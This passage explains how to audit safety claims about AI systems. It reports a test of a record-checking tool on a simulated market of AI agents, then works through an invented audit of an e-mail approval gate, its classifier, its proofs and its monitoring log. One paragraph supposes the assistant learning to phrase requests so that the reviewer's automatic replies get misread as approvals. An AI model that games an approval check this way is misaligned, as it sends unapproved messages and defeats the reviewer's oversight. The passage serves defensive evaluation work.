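Zhu and Chang tested the tool on simulated hotel sales between AI buyers and sellers. They signed a list of 30 planned transactions before the agents started. With all 30 final records, the tool passed the claims about coverage and accounting. When they removed one record, the other 29 still formed an intact, correctly signed chain, but the tool returned "inconclusive" for coverage and no longer approved even a descriptive report. When they instead withheld the buyers' private data, coverage passed but the economic claims became inconclusive, as Zhu and Chang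 had predicted in writing.

The tool applied equally strict checks to 1,392 older records. A guardrail appeared to improve results by 37.6 points, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the tool did not confirm a stable effect. It marked an earlier comparison invalid because the groups with and without the guardrail had used different offer formats. It also gave the expected result on all 11 faults the researchers designed and raised no false alarms on eight harmless changes.

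These tests cover only one simulated market, and a single operator held all the signing keys. The tool also cannot detect a transaction that never entered the system. In an unplanned follow-up, another language model, given the tool's specification, correctly predicted only three of the 11 verdicts, which suggests that the specification may be ambiguous. Zhu and Chang identified a likely improvement but did not adopt it, partly because they would have been testing the revised specification on the same 11 cases it was written to fit.

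The office can use the same approach by committing to a list of test tasks before the assistant attempts them. If the office later hands over 499 results out of 500, the auditor knows that one is missing and can't assume it was a success.

### A hypothetical audit of the approval agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. A reviewer answers an assistant's requests by e-mail, and a small trained classifier (the detector) decides whether her reply is an approval. A gate forwards a message only if the detector has reported an approval for that exact text and recipient. The company claims that no unapproved message can leave the office. It submits eight proofs, a monitoring log and an average training reward of 0.94.

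The company has formalised eight of the 12 hazards on its list. The eight include a change to the text after approval, a different recipient and a second message sent under one approval. The other four are false statements, another customer's data in a draft, an insulting tone, and a reviewer who approves without reading. The auditor does not report this as 67% safety, because those four could cause most of the harm.

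All eight proofs concern the gate, so they are evidence about an artefact. The auditor sets the training reward aside because it is a graded score for earlier versions of the assistant. A second verifier accepts all eight proofs, and the deployed gate's hash matches that of a fresh build from the verified source.

Next, the auditor looks for wrong programs that satisfy the specifications and finds a gate that never forwards anything. This gate shows that the proofs cannot support a claim that approved messages arrive, but it does not weaken the safety claim.

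The log contains 600,000 steps under the current assistant with no departure from the environment model. At 95% confidence, the probability of a departure in a 200-step episode is therefore at most about 1 in 1,000. But the monitor relies on the detector's output.

The auditor therefore tests the detector against the reviewer's records. In a sample of 20,000 attempts that the reviewer did not approve, the detector wrongly reports approval for 20, an error rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the gate would forward about 10 messages per 10,000 unapproved attempts, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 15, even though all eight proofs are valid.

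Further training could let more unapproved messages through. Suppose the assistant learns to phrase some requests so that the reviewer's automatic reply looks like an approval. If 2% of unapproved attempts use this phrasing and the detector misreads half of the replies, about 1% of unapproved attempts get through, or 100 in 10,000. The estimate of 0.1% therefore applies only until the company retrains the assistant or changes how the reviewer responds. Replacing the e-mail replies with a signed approval button would remove the need for the detector, but the company would then have to verify the new gate.

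The auditor reports these findings:

| Claim | Finding | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| The gate satisfies the eight formal rules in the environment model | Supported | Two verifiers accept the proofs, and the deployed gate matches the verified source |
| The monitor recorded no departure in 600,000 steps | Supported | The log is complete for those steps |
| A 200-step episode contains a departure visible to the monitor with probability of at most about 1 in 1,000 | Supported with conditions | 95% confidence; future episodes must resemble the recorded ones |
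| The gate stops about 99.9% of unapproved attempts | Supported with conditions | The assistant, the detector and the reviewer's way of replying stay the same, and the assistant has no other way to send messages |
| No unapproved message can leave the office | Unsupported | The detector test contradicts it |
| Approved messages reach the customer | Unsupported | A gate that forwards nothing satisfies all eight rules |
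| The system prevents the other four hazards | Unsupported | The company has neither formalised nor tested them |
| The assistant would follow the rules without the gate | Unsupported | The proofs concern the gate, and the training reward concerns earlier versions of the assistant |
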